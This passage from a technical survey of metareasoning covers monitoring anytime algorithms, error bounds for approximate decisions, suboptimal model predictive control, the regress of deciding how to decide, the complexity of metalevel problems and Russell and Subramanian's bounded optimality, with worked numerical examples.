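The resulting policy stops as soon as quality reaches 0.90, or at five seconds if it hasn't. Its average value is 0.70, compared with 0.62 for always stopping after three seconds. It leaves the agent with a poor answer in 7.5% of runs, instead of 25%.

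Looking usually costs something, because the monitor uses processing time to evaluate the answer. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore let the monitor choose how long to run the algorithm before doing anything else, and whether to look at the end of that time or simply act. If each look costs $C$, the calculation becomes

$$V(q,t) = \max_{\Delta t} \max\Big\{ \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q, t, \Delta t)\, U(q', t+\Delta t),\;\; \sum_{q'} P(q' \mid q, t, \Delta t)\, V(q', t+\Delta t) - C \Big\}$$

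The highest possible value is still 0.70, reached when looking doesn't reduce value. If each look reduces value by 0.04, the best plan is to look once, after two seconds. The agent should stop if quality has reached 0.90, and otherwise run the algorithm for two more seconds and act without looking again. This plan is worth 0.63. If each look reduces value by more than 0.05, the best plan is again to stop after three seconds without looking.

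A monitor can also adjust a running system of contract algorithms. In Zilberstein's account, when one part finishes, the monitor measures the quality of that part's result and redivides the remaining time among the other parts. He describes a simulated robot that split its time in this way between interpreting camera images and planning a path. The planner took roughly 30% of the time a standard search needed to finish, and its paths were about 10% longer than the shortest one.

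### How well monitors perform

Hansen and Zilberstein's calculation gives the best possible policy if the table of chances is correct and the current quality captures everything about the run so far that helps predict its future. The second condition holds in the example. In practice, two runs may both be at 0.70, one after steady gains and the other after several seconds without improvement. The first seems more likely to improve, but a monitor that uses only current quality must treat them alike.

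Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, tested an alternative that uses the full sequence of solution qualities in a run. Their performance profile tree has a branch for each sequence that occurred in past runs. To decide whether to continue, the agent follows the branch that matches its current run so far and considers only how past runs continued from there.

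They compared the tree with two other methods on two practical problems. One was to plan delivery routes, using data from a dispatch centre with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries. The other was to schedule 100 jobs on a machine so as to minimise lateness. They compiled the profiles from 1,000 routing problems and 10,000 scheduling problems, then tested each method on new ones at many different costs of computing. The score was the lowest total cost achievable with hindsight, divided by the total cost the method incurred, so 1 is perfect. At the cost of computing that suited each method least, the average scores were:

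| Method | Routing | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, from an average profile | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic program | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Performance profile tree | 0.93 | 0.99 |

All three did well when computing carried no penalty or an extremely large one, because the right decision was obvious. Between those extremes, the dynamic program often did much worse than no monitoring. It didn't distinguish runs that had levelled off from runs that were still improving, so it kept computing for too long. Monitoring helps only if the monitor's observations predict the rest of the run well.

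The tree needs a lot of data. Exact measurements of quality would put almost every run on its own branch, so Larson and Sandholm grouped the measurements into ranges. When they compiled the profiles from as few as 50 problems, every method did worse, though the methods ranked in the same order. The tree can also record other features of an answer. When they added how evenly the trucks shared the work, the routing score rose from 0.94 to 0.97 at one penalty for computing time and by less at the others.

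Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018), did without past runs. Their monitor records the quality of the current run about every tenth of a second and fits a curve to the readings, such as

$$\hat{q}(t) = \theta_1 \arctan(t + \theta_2) + \theta_3$$

The monitor fits a curve to the solution quality measured so far. The curve rises and then levels off, as quality does in most anytime algorithms. The monitor extends the curve into the future, subtracts a penalty for the time used, and stops the algorithm if no later point is better than the current one. Otherwise, it fits the curve again at the next reading.

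On travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, this monitor lost between 1.1% and 1.6% of the best possible utility on average, while Hansen and Zilberstein's lost between 1.8% and 3.7%. When they looked only one step ahead, the losses rose to between 14% and 37% for the new monitor and between 34% and 57% for the older one. The new monitor also did better on scheduling and assignment problems. In a simulated robot that planned paths around obstacles, it scored 88, 88 and 87 on three maps, while the older monitor scored 79, 56 and 71.

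Hansen and Zilberstein's proof that their policy is optimal assumes an exact profile, so these results don't contradict it. Svegliato and colleagues point out that a real profile groups time and quality into coarse ranges, describes problems other than the one being solved, and depends on the processor and memory available when it was compiled. Compiling one can also take hours or more, because the designer often has to solve over a thousand problems to completion.

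A fitted curve can miss sudden improvements. In the two-level example, a run that has stayed at 0.50 for two seconds gives a flat line, so the monitor would predict no improvement and stop. Past runs would have shown that it has an even chance of reaching 0.90 in the next second. Online prediction therefore suits algorithms that improve smoothly, and a prepared profile is more useful for those that improve in rare jumps.

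Svegliato and colleagues also tried their monitor on a real robot, whose planner reduced the probability of hitting an obstacle the longer it ran. The robot went around a group of boxes when the penalty for delay was low, but took a dangerous path between them when the penalty was high. The monitor was working correctly, and a more accurate one would not have kept the robot off that path, because the utility function made a quick answer worth more than a safe one.

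### What a monitor can miss

A monitor needs a measure of how good the current answer is, which is often as hard to compute as the best answer. In the travelling salesman problem, true quality is the length of the shortest trip divided by the length of the current one, but the shortest length is unknown until the problem is solved. Svegliato and colleagues instead used a lower limit on the shortest length, which a program can calculate quickly. If the limit is 80 km and the current trip is 100 km, estimated quality is 0.80. If the shortest trip is 95 km, true quality is 0.95. The estimate is never higher than true quality, so an agent that requires a quality of 0.75 can safely accept this trip.

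The robot has no such protection. Its planner calculates the probability of a collision from a map, and if an obstacle is missing from the map, the calculated risk may keep falling while the true risk stays the same. The monitor would record steady progress and stop the planner at a path that appears very safe.

Profiles can also mislead when the problems change. Suppose the agent in the example meets a new kind of problem, on which answer quality never exceeds 0.50. Its monitor will predict an improvement every second, so the agent will run for the full five seconds and get a net value of 0.20, when stopping after one second would have given it 0.44. Here the agent loses only time. The error is more dangerous if the profile leads the agent to stop early and act on an unchecked answer. An agent that always acts after three seconds, because three seconds used to be enough, will act on an answer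 of quality 0.50 every time it meets one of these problems.

Even on familiar problems, an average does not show how often answers are bad. Greenwald and Zilberstein illustrate this with two distributions of travel time that have the same average but different chances of missing a deadline. In the example, average quality after three seconds is 0.80, but a quarter of the answers have quality 0.50 and the rest average 0.90. If answers below 0.60 are useless, the expected value of a three-second answer is only $0.75 \times 0.90 = 0.675$ before subtracting the penalty for time. The best fixed stopping time then rises from three seconds to four.

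An operator who cares about the worst answers can limit how often they occur, as in the third of Simon's decision rules. If at most 10% of answers are allowed to have quality 0.50, an agent that never looks must run for the full five seconds, which lowers the share to 7.5% and the net value to 0.57. Monitoring also meets the limit if looking does not reduce the net value, which is then 0.70. But when each look subtracts 0.04, the best plan leaves 12.5% of answers at 0.50. A monitor that maximises expected utility can therefore break the limit unless the designer includes the limit in its calculation.

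To apply such a limit, the designer needs the full distribution of answer quality at each moment, including the rare bad answers, but past runs provide little evidence about those. If an algorithm gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 problems, a profile compiled from 1,000 problems has about a 90% chance of containing no disastrous answers.

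## Error bounds that settle a decision

Unlike a record of past runs, an error bound can rule out a disastrous answer that has never occurred before, because it limits the error in every case it covers. With such a bound, an agent can sometimes prove that an approximate answer is good enough to act on without working out the exact one.

### When the lead is large enough

Suppose an agent estimates the value of each act, and every estimate $\hat U$ is within $e$ of the true value $U$. The agent takes act $a$, which has the highest estimate. For any other act $b$,

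$$U(a) \;\ge\; \hat U(a) - e \;\ge\; \hat U(b) - e \;\ge\; U(b) - 2e$$

so $a$ is at most $2e$ worse than the best act. The full loss is possible. If $e$ is 1 and the agent estimates both acts at 5, their true values could be 4 and 6, and the agent might take the one worth 4.

A lead in the estimates reduces the possible loss. If $a$'s estimate is higher than $b$'s by $d$, the same steps show that $a$ is worse than $b$ by at most $2e - d$. With $e = 1$, a lead of 1.5 leaves a possible loss of 0.5, and an act that leads every other act by more than 2 is certainly the best. More precise estimates could not change the choice in that case, so the agent should stop refining them.

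If some estimates are more accurate than others, the agent should add the two error bounds instead of doubling the larger one. On the first road, the robot's estimate of a 0.4% danger was off by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the value of crossing is within 1.01 of 5.96. Waiting is worth exactly 4, so crossing leads by an estimated 1.96. Doubling the larger bound gives $2 \times 1.01 = 2.02$, which is more than that lead, so the choice stays open. Adding the bounds gives only 1.01, because the value of waiting has no error, so crossing is certainly better. An error that raises both estimates by the same amount, such as one from a faulty sensor, doesn't affect the comparison.

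### How errors build up over many decisions

Most agents choose repeatedly, and each act affects what they can do later. They can use a value function, which assigns each state an estimate of the total reward obtainable from there. Later rewards count for less because the agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A greedy agent takes the act with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state.

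Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened a result that Dimitri Bertsekas had published in 1987. They proved that if the value function is within $e$ of the best achievable value in every state, a greedy agent loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with an agent that acts perfectly. The proof starts from the state where the greedy agent loses most. Call that loss $L$. By the $2e$ rule, the agent's act there would be at most $2\gamma e$ worse than the best one if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. (The factor $\gamma$ appears because the errors are in the value of the next state.) But the agent carries on being greedy, which loses at most another $L$, discounted by one step. So $L \le 2\gamma e + \gamma L$, and solving for $L$ gives the bound.

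With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.1$, the bound is 19.8, or 198 times the largest error in any estimate. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same $e$, it is 1.8.

Errors can build up this far. For example, a robot standing in a yard in the rain loses 0.19 a minute. It can go indoors and stay there without losing anything, so the true value of both places is 0. But its value function is off by 0.1 in each place, giving 0.1 for the yard and −0.1 for indoors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot estimates that going in is worth $0.99 \times (-0.1) = -0.099$ and staying out is worth $-0.19 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = -0.091$, so it stays out. A minute later it faces the same choice with the same estimates, so it stays out forever, losing only 0.19 with each decision but a discounted total of $0.19/0.01 = 19$.

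In most problems the bound is far too pessimistic, because it assumes the errors make the wrong act look best at every step. If the act that looked best led by more than $2\gamma e$ (here 0.198) in every state, the greedy agent would lose nothing, but the bound would still be 19.8.

The theorem is also difficult to apply because nobody can calculate $e$ without knowing the best achievable values, a point Singh and Yee credit to Williams and Baird. Singh and Yee instead bound $e$ using a 1971 result by Porteus. The agent recalculates the value of every state by looking one step ahead, and notes the largest change, $\delta$. Then $e$ is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the rain example, the value of the yard changes most, from 0.1 to −0.091, so $\delta$ is 0.191 and the agent can conclude only that $e$ is at most 19.1. With that bound on $e$, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most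 about 3,780. This guarantee is correct, but it is useless because no behaviour in this problem could lose more than 19.

Belomestny (2021) similarly criticizes general bounds on the losses of learning agents because they are typically pessimistic and depend on unknown quantities. The alternative is to calculate an upper limit on the best value achievable in the particular problem. The loss from the agent's current policy is at most the difference between that limit and the policy's value.

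### Certificates from search

Some search programs produce bounds of this kind as they run. Branch and bound, a standard method for scheduling and routing problems, divides a problem into parts and calculates a lower bound on the cost of any solution in each part. It discards any part whose bound is higher than the cost of the best solution found so far. The lowest possible cost therefore always lies between the smallest bound among the remaining parts and the cost of that best solution.

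In the travelling salesman example, an agent with a 100 km trip and a lower bound of 80 km knows that its trip is at most 25% longer than the shortest one. If further search raises the lower bound to 94 km, the agent can guarantee that the same trip is at most 6.4% longer.

The decision determines how much of the gap the agent needs to close. A driver with fuel for 110 km can leave as soon as the program finds the 100 km trip, whatever the lower bound is. A driver with fuel for 75 km can give up as soon as the lower bound reaches 80 km, even if the program hasn't found a trip. Only a driver who insists on the shortest trip needs the two bounds to meet.

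Proving that a solution is good enough can take as long as finding it. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, give the example of a program that decides which power lines to switch on or off. It found the best solution after about 57 seconds but took nearly 120 to prove that the solution met the stopping tolerance. Clarke and Stellato stop such programs when a neural network predicts that the current solution is close to optimal. This cut running time by more than 60% on five of six families of problems, but the guarantee then holds only with 95% probability and only for problems like those used to calibrate the method.

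Other programs fix the guarantee in advance. A* search finds a cheapest path by always extending the partial path $n$ with the lowest $g(n) + h(n)$, where $g(n)$ is the cost so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. Weighted A* uses $g(n) + w\,h(n)$ instead, with $w$ above 1. This favours paths that seem close to the goal, so the program usually finishes sooner, and the path it finds costs at most $w$ times the minimum. To see why, suppose it finishes with a path of cost $C$ when the cheapest costs $C^*$. Some partial path $n$ along a cheapest route was still waiting, and the program preferred the finished path, so

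$$C \;\le\; g(n) + w\,h(n) \;\le\; w\,\big(g(n) + h(n)\big) \;\le\; w\,C^*$$

The path found is often closer to the minimum than $w$ guarantees. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (Thayer and Ruml, 2010) describes a tighter bound that the program can calculate during the search by dividing the cost of its best path by the lowest unweighted $g(n) + h(n)$ among the partial paths still waiting. If the best path costs 120 and that lowest figure is 100, the path is within 20% of the minimum, even if $w$ was 1.5. The program can then lower $w$ and keep searching, which makes it an anytime algorithm with a guarantee for each answer. Thayer and Ruml compared several ways to do this on eight kinds of problem. The most successful kept the unfinished search and lowered $w$ after each new solution to the next value on a schedule or the calculated bound, whichever was lower.

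### Stable control without the best plan

A controller for a vehicle or a chemical plant may have only a fraction of a second to choose each action. In model predictive control, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the system's new state, and plans again. Finding the best plan each time is often impractical when the system is nonlinear, and a worse plan could in principle keep the system from ever settling at its target.

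Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, proved that the system settles anyway under mild conditions. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, list such conditions. The controller must start with a feasible plan, one that respects every limit and ends in a region around the target where a simple backup rule works. The rule must keep the system inside that region, and each step under it must reduce the estimated cost of reaching the target by at least the cost of the step. From then on, the controller can use any feasible new plan that costs no more than the rest of the old plan plus one backup step at the end. Very near the target, the plan must also cost no more than the estimated cost of reaching the target from the current state.

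Suppose the current plan costs 10 and its first step costs 3. After the controller takes that step, the rest of the plan costs 7, and adding a backup step cannot raise this. If the optimiser has found a feasible plan that costs 6.5 when time runs out, the controller should use it, even if the best plan would have cost 5. If the optimiser has found nothing better than 7, the controller can continue with the old plan. Either way, the predicted cost falls by at least the cost of the step just taken. It can't fall below zero, so the cost of each step must shrink towards zero, which happens only as the system approaches its target. The controller never has to calculate how far its plan is from the best one.

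In some recent designs, the optimiser starts from the old plan, shifted forward by one step, and can stop early. *REAP-T* (2025), a software toolbox, accepts a new plan only if it has a lower objective value than the shifted old one, because stopping early could otherwise make the system unstable. Kamaldar (2026), in *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control*, proves that a controller whose optimiser starts from the shifted plan can keep the system stable even when the optimiser stops early.

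A time limit alone gives no such guarantee. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a driving controller that plans ten times a second. In 150 simulated scenarios, a 90-millisecond limit reduced the longest planning time from 5.74 seconds to 104 milliseconds, and in 11.9% of cases the controller used the best plan found before the limit. The limit does not ensure that these unfinished plans are good enough. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the same point about fixed numbers of iterations. It recommends checking that each plan respects the motor limits and other constraints, is consistent with the system's dynamics, and arrived in time before accepting it.

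Another approach is to test the approximate controller before anyone uses it. Sambharya, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers*, search for the starting state from which a given controller performs worst. For a controller that balanced an inverted pendulum using a linear approximation of its motion, they could guarantee stability when it planned three, four or five steps ahead, but not six. Planning further ahead doesn't help if the approximation is less accurate at later steps.

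They also found a drawback to requiring every plan to end at the target, which designers often do to secure guarantees. In a system of two water tanks, a simplified controller could always find a plan without this requirement, but with it there was sometimes no feasible plan even at the start, when the pumps were too limited or the horizon was too short. Theorems that assume a feasible plan don't apply in those cases.

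### What the bounds assume

All of these guarantees are about a model, so they have the same weakness as the robot's planner. If a map leaves out a wall, branch and bound can prove that a route through the wall is the shortest.

Some bounds can allow for errors in the model, if the agent knows how large those errors are. The bound of 19.8 assumed the agent knew every immediate reward exactly. Singh and Yee show that it rises to 39.8 if the agent's reward estimates are also off by up to 0.1. *Suboptimal and Reduced-Order MPC via Timescale Separation* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) proves stability for a controller that runs only a few steps of its optimiser and ignores part of the system, such as the electrical behaviour of a robot arm's motor. The proof requires that the ignored part settle quickly and that the controller update often enough.

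Pannocchia and colleagues also prove that their controllers tolerate small disturbances and measurement errors just as well as controllers that find the best plan. The proof shows that disturbances below some size are safe, though that size may be very small. A larger disturbance can put the system in a state where the old plan is no longer feasible. They point out that nobody can guarantee that real disturbances will stay within the range a designer allowed for, so a practical controller needs a way to recover when they don't.

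The $2e$ rule and Singh and Yee's theorem also need a limit on the largest error. A small average error is not enough, because an agent that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high. For example, suppose a planner compares 10,000 routes. Its estimates are exact for 9,999 of them, the best of which is worth 5. The last route crosses a weak bridge and is worth −1,000, but the planner estimates it at 6. The average error is about 0.1. If no error were larger than that, the planner's choice would be at most 0.2 worse than the best route. Instead, it chooses the bridge, which is 1,005 worse.

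This is a serious problem for learned value functions, because training usually reduces the average error on the training data and leaves the largest error unknown. Singh and Yee noted that there were few guarantees that learning would produce accurate values.

Finally, a bound on lost utility is only as useful as the utility function. Singh and Yee give the example of an agent whose only task is to reach a goal. If the goal is worth 1 and is 50 steps away, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ its discounted value is about 0.005. An agent that never reaches the goal loses only that much, so it could fail completely and still meet a guarantee of near-optimal performance. A bound can also allow a small chance of a large harm. If a collision reduces utility by 1,000, a guarantee that the agent loses at most 19.8 still permits almost a 2% chance of an immediate collision.

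An operator who wants to limit harm should therefore apply the error bound to the harm itself. On the first road, even the lowest chance of danger within the bound, 0.3%, is thirty times the operator's limit of one collision in 10,000.

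## The cost of judging one's own reasoning, and bounded optimality

The earlier examples left out the time the robot spends calculating that the road check has a net value of 1.91. Suppose the robot meets four roads equally often, with a 0.05%, 0.4%, 0.58% and 5% chance of danger. If it always runs the check, it gains about 1.05 per road. If it first calculates the check's value and runs the check only where that value is positive, it gains about 1.30 per road, minus the loss from the time the calculation takes. The calculation is therefore worthwhile only if that loss is less than 0.25. If the loss is 0.3, the robot should check every road without first calculating the check's value.

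But comparing those two policies was also a calculation, and the robot would have to decide whether it was worth doing. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, describes how the economist John Conlisk formalized this problem. If $P$ is a decision problem, then $F(P)$ is the problem of solving $P$ while counting the cost of deliberation. Solving $F(P)$ also takes deliberation, so the agent should solve $F(F(P))$, and so on without end. Economists who count deliberation costs almost always stop at $F(P)$ and assume that it is good enough.

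### Is there a rational place to stop?

The regress is a problem for economic theory as well as for agents. An economist might explain a poor choice by saying that the agent used the best decision procedure its resources allowed. But if choosing well is hard, choosing the best procedure should be hard too. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the explanation is still consistent.

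In one of his examples, an agent can take \$100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and \$200 otherwise. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Its options therefore include running a test, and it may be unsure how long the test will take, so its options also include finding out about tests. Lipman starts with the set of acts $D_0$ and repeatedly applies an operation $F$, which adds every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty about the options it already has. The regress stops if there is a set for which

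$$D = F(D)$$

because that set already contains every way of thinking about its own members.

Lipman proved that such a set exists, but the infinite sequence $D_0, D_1, D_2, \dots$ may not reach it, because an agent could plan to run one computation from each level in turn, and that plan belongs to no finite level. The construction has to continue past all the finite levels, through the transfinite ordinals. His proof also assumes a limit on how much an agent can learn from any single computation.

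The economist, not the agent, goes through this sequence. Lipman holds that the agent must choose whatever looks best to it once the model includes every option and the agent's view of each. This removes the inconsistency from the economist's model but doesn't help the agent choose well, because its view may be completely wrong. The proof doesn't show how to construct the set, and it takes the agent's perceptions as given. Lipman also notes that no procedure in the set can resolve uncertainty about itself.

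People do stop deliberating about how to deliberate. Hanti Lin writes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that the difficulty for philosophers is to explain what makes it rational for people to stop where they do. Holly Smith (1991), in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem at all. The regress depends on the premise that a choice is rational only if the agent also chose its method rationally, which is doubtful. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road has no time to compare methods of deciding, but braking is still rational if the habit is a good one for such moments. However, somebody has to judge whether the habit is good, and the driver can't do that while braking.

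### How hard the metalevel problem is

The regress would matter little in practice if each level were much easier than the one below. But Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that the first metalevel problem is often very hard. They study three problems that most metareasoning systems have to solve in some form.

In the first, an agent divides its time among several anytime algorithms. A newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much it would save in each city after any amount of computing. In those five hours, it does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. If it had six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4. The extra hour changes the best plan completely, so the company can't find that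 plan by adding an hour at a time to a shorter one.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed plan is easy to check, but a fast method for finding plans in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In their proof, each algorithm saves nothing during a set-up phase and then improves steadily until it levels off. The agent must choose which set-up phases to spend time on, as a hiker chooses which items to fit into a knapsack. If every extra hour in a city saved less than the one before, the problem would be easy, because the company could give each hour to the city where it saves most. But real algorithms often have a set-up phase, or improve again after a pause when they switch methods.

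The second problem is to decide which act to evaluate next. Suppose a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, while a failed dig is worth 0 and not digging is worth 1. The chance of gold is one in eight, and the chances of silver and copper are each one in two. The silver test takes three units of time, and the other tests take two each. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times in 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. This plan is worth about 2.28 on average, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper and 2.23 for the best plan that starts with gold.

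Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing even the first test is NP-hard. This holds when each act needs only one test with two possible results, and every act turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. But in the digging example a wrong first test loses at most 0.05, so a hard metalevel problem doesn't always need an exact solution.

In the third problem, an agent chooses tests to find out what situation it is in. A robot finds a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but trying either in the wrong place destroys the robot. Walking away is worth 0. The robot can drop an object and listen for it to land, check whether it is inside a building, or check whether it can walk around the gap. With time for two tests, it should drop the object first and use the result to choose the second, which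 gives an expected utility of 5/12, compared with 1/3 if it starts with either of the other tests.

This problem is NP-hard if the situation fixes the answer to every test. If some answers are random, it is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The agent then has to plan for every possible series of answers. A robot that can't find the best plan is still safe here, because it can walk away whenever it is unsure.

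These theorems concern the hardest cases. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that the metareasoning decision theory recommends is not always feasible, but they don't regard the theorems as an argument against metareasoning.

### Deciding when to think during a journey

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Christopher Lin and colleagues studied an agent that plans as it goes, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step the agent either takes the action its current plan recommends or pauses to let its planner run a little longer, and the world may change during the pause. Lin and colleagues combined the state of the world and the state of the planner into one Markov decision process, whose best policy determines when to think and when to act.

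Lin and colleagues proved that the time needed to solve this combined problem is at most a polynomial function of the time the planner needs to finish. When the planner itself runs in polynomial time, the metareasoning problem is P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Conitzer and Sandholm's problems are harder because their agents choose among many computations that can be combined in exponentially many ways, while Lin and colleagues' agent only decides whether to keep running a single planner.

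Even so, Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably longer than solving the planning problem itself, so the agent would have to decide how to divide its time between the two, which restarts the regress. Setting up the combined problem may require running the planner to the end, by which time no planning is left to schedule. The proof also assumes that the agent already knows what every step of its planner will produce.

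Their practical method looks one step ahead. The planner keeps an upper bound on the cost of reaching the goal with each act, and the method assumes that the next round of thinking will lower each bound by no more than the last round did. It uses this assumption to estimate whether more thinking would change the chosen act and how much that change would reduce the cost. The estimate takes little time, and the agent makes it without first reasoning about whether to do so.

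How much could any such method help? Lin and colleagues define the *metareasoning gap* as the expected cost of following the initial plan divided by the expected cost under the best possible metareasoning. Nobody can easily calculate the second figure, so they replace it with the cost of the best plan when thinking is free. This gives an upper limit on the gap. They tested their method in simulated grids of 100 by 100 cells, where winds push the agent about:

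| Test | Cost of initial plan | Cost of best plan | Upper limit on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, varying cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Random winds, varying cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Very high costs at the starting point | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Agent drifts while thinking, recovery hard | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Agent drifts while thinking, recovery easier | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

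With random winds, the method beat every simpler rule at every setting, including rules that used the best fixed number of thinking rounds, chosen in advance. When the penalty for thinking and acting was very high at the starting point, the agent moved on quickly and did its thinking elsewhere.

It did poorly in the fourth test, where the wind carried the agent away from the goal whenever it paused. The best policy was to think for one to three rounds and then go. The agent often did this, but sometimes it drifted into a cell it had never visited. It had no record of how fast its bounds were falling there, so it had to think again, and it drifted into another unfamiliar cell. Stopping to think can therefore repeatedly worsen the position of an agent that treats pausing as harmless.

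The last test added a helpful wind that gave the agent a way back, and the method performed much better. Lin and colleagues also tried predicting ahead over several rounds of thinking. In theory this should prevent the agent from stopping too early, but the prediction errors accumulated and the method performed poorly.

Eric Horvitz and John Breese had asked in 1990 how an agent should divide a fixed amount of time between metareasoning and solving the problem. For example, suppose a solver does one unit of work per second, and each second the agent first spends on choosing a method adds one unit per second to that speed. If the agent has $T$ seconds and spends $m$ of them choosing, it completes

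$$(1 + m)(T - m)$$

units of work. The best choice is $m = (T-1)/2$. With three seconds, the agent should spend one on choosing, and it completes 4 units of work instead of 3. With ten seconds it should spend 4.5, and with one second or less it should start solving at once. The agent can apply this rule almost instantly, but only because somebody has already worked out how metareasoning affects the solver's speed.

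### Choosing the program instead of the computation

Russell and Subramanian turn this last point into a general answer to the regress. A designer controls the agent's program, and the program determines all of its computations and acts. They therefore ask which program is best for a given machine, and contrast this with three older standards:

| Standard | What has to be the best | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
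| Perfect rationality | Each act, at the moment the agent takes it | No real machine can always compute it in time |
| Calculative rationality | The act that was best when deliberation began | The answer may come far too late |
| Metalevel rationality | Each series of computations, with the act it leads to | Finding the series can be harder than the original problem |
| Bounded optimality | The program | The designer has to find it |

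In their formal definition, an agent function $f$ assigns an act to every possible history of what the agent has perceived. The designer has a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, with a probability for each, and $V(f, \mathbf{E})$ is the average utility that $f$ achieves in them. A perfectly rational agent has the function

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

where the maximum is over all functions, including those that no machine could compute in time. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, a bounded-optimal agent has the program

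$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The value of a program includes the effects of any delay, so a chess program that searches every line to the end has a low value in a tournament because it would lose on time.

At least one bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results. A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, for example, can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian say they are not yet ready to identify which is best.

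The regress ends because the agent doesn't have to justify its way of deciding. Its program can include metareasoning or omit it, whichever gives better results. If calculating the value of the check at the roadside lowers utility by 0.3, the bounded-optimal program for those four roads may run the check every time.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a small class of problems. Their example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and either sends the letter to a bin or rejects it. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine jams if it has not dealt with the current one by then. It has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a fixed sequence of these networks. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the output of the most accurate network that has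 finished.

If the machine knew the deadline in advance, the best program would be the most accurate network that could finish in time. If each second of delay had a fixed cost instead, the best program would be the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting that cost. In both cases one network is enough. With an unpredictable deadline, a sequence can be better. If the $i$th step finishes at time $T_i$, the best result available by then has quality $Q_i$, and $P_d(t)$ is the probability that the deadline comes by time $t$, a program of $m$ steps is worth

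$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[P_d(T_{i+1}) - P_d(T_i)\big]\, Q_i$$

where $P_d(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1, because the last result stays available until the deadline.

Suppose a correctly sorted letter is worth 1, a wrongly sorted one 0 and a rejected one 0.1. One network takes two seconds and is right half the time, and another takes six seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. Every program can start with rejection as its default, since that takes no time:

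| Program after the default | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Slow network only | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.50 |

The machine should run the fast network and then the slow one. It doesn't need to estimate the value of each computation as it works, because the designer has already done so for all letters.

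Russell and Subramanian proved that some optimal program runs its networks in order of increasing quality, so a designer with many networks doesn't have to try every order. They also give an algorithm that finds the best sequence. In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence achieved about 7% more utility on the same machine. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable.

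### Programs that need only a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a small change in the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program has the property if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

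$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \;\ge\; V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

where $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast. In other words, the program would match any rival's worst case in all sufficiently complex environments if it had a machine faster by some fixed factor. Computer scientists judge algorithms in a similar way when they ignore constant factors in running time.

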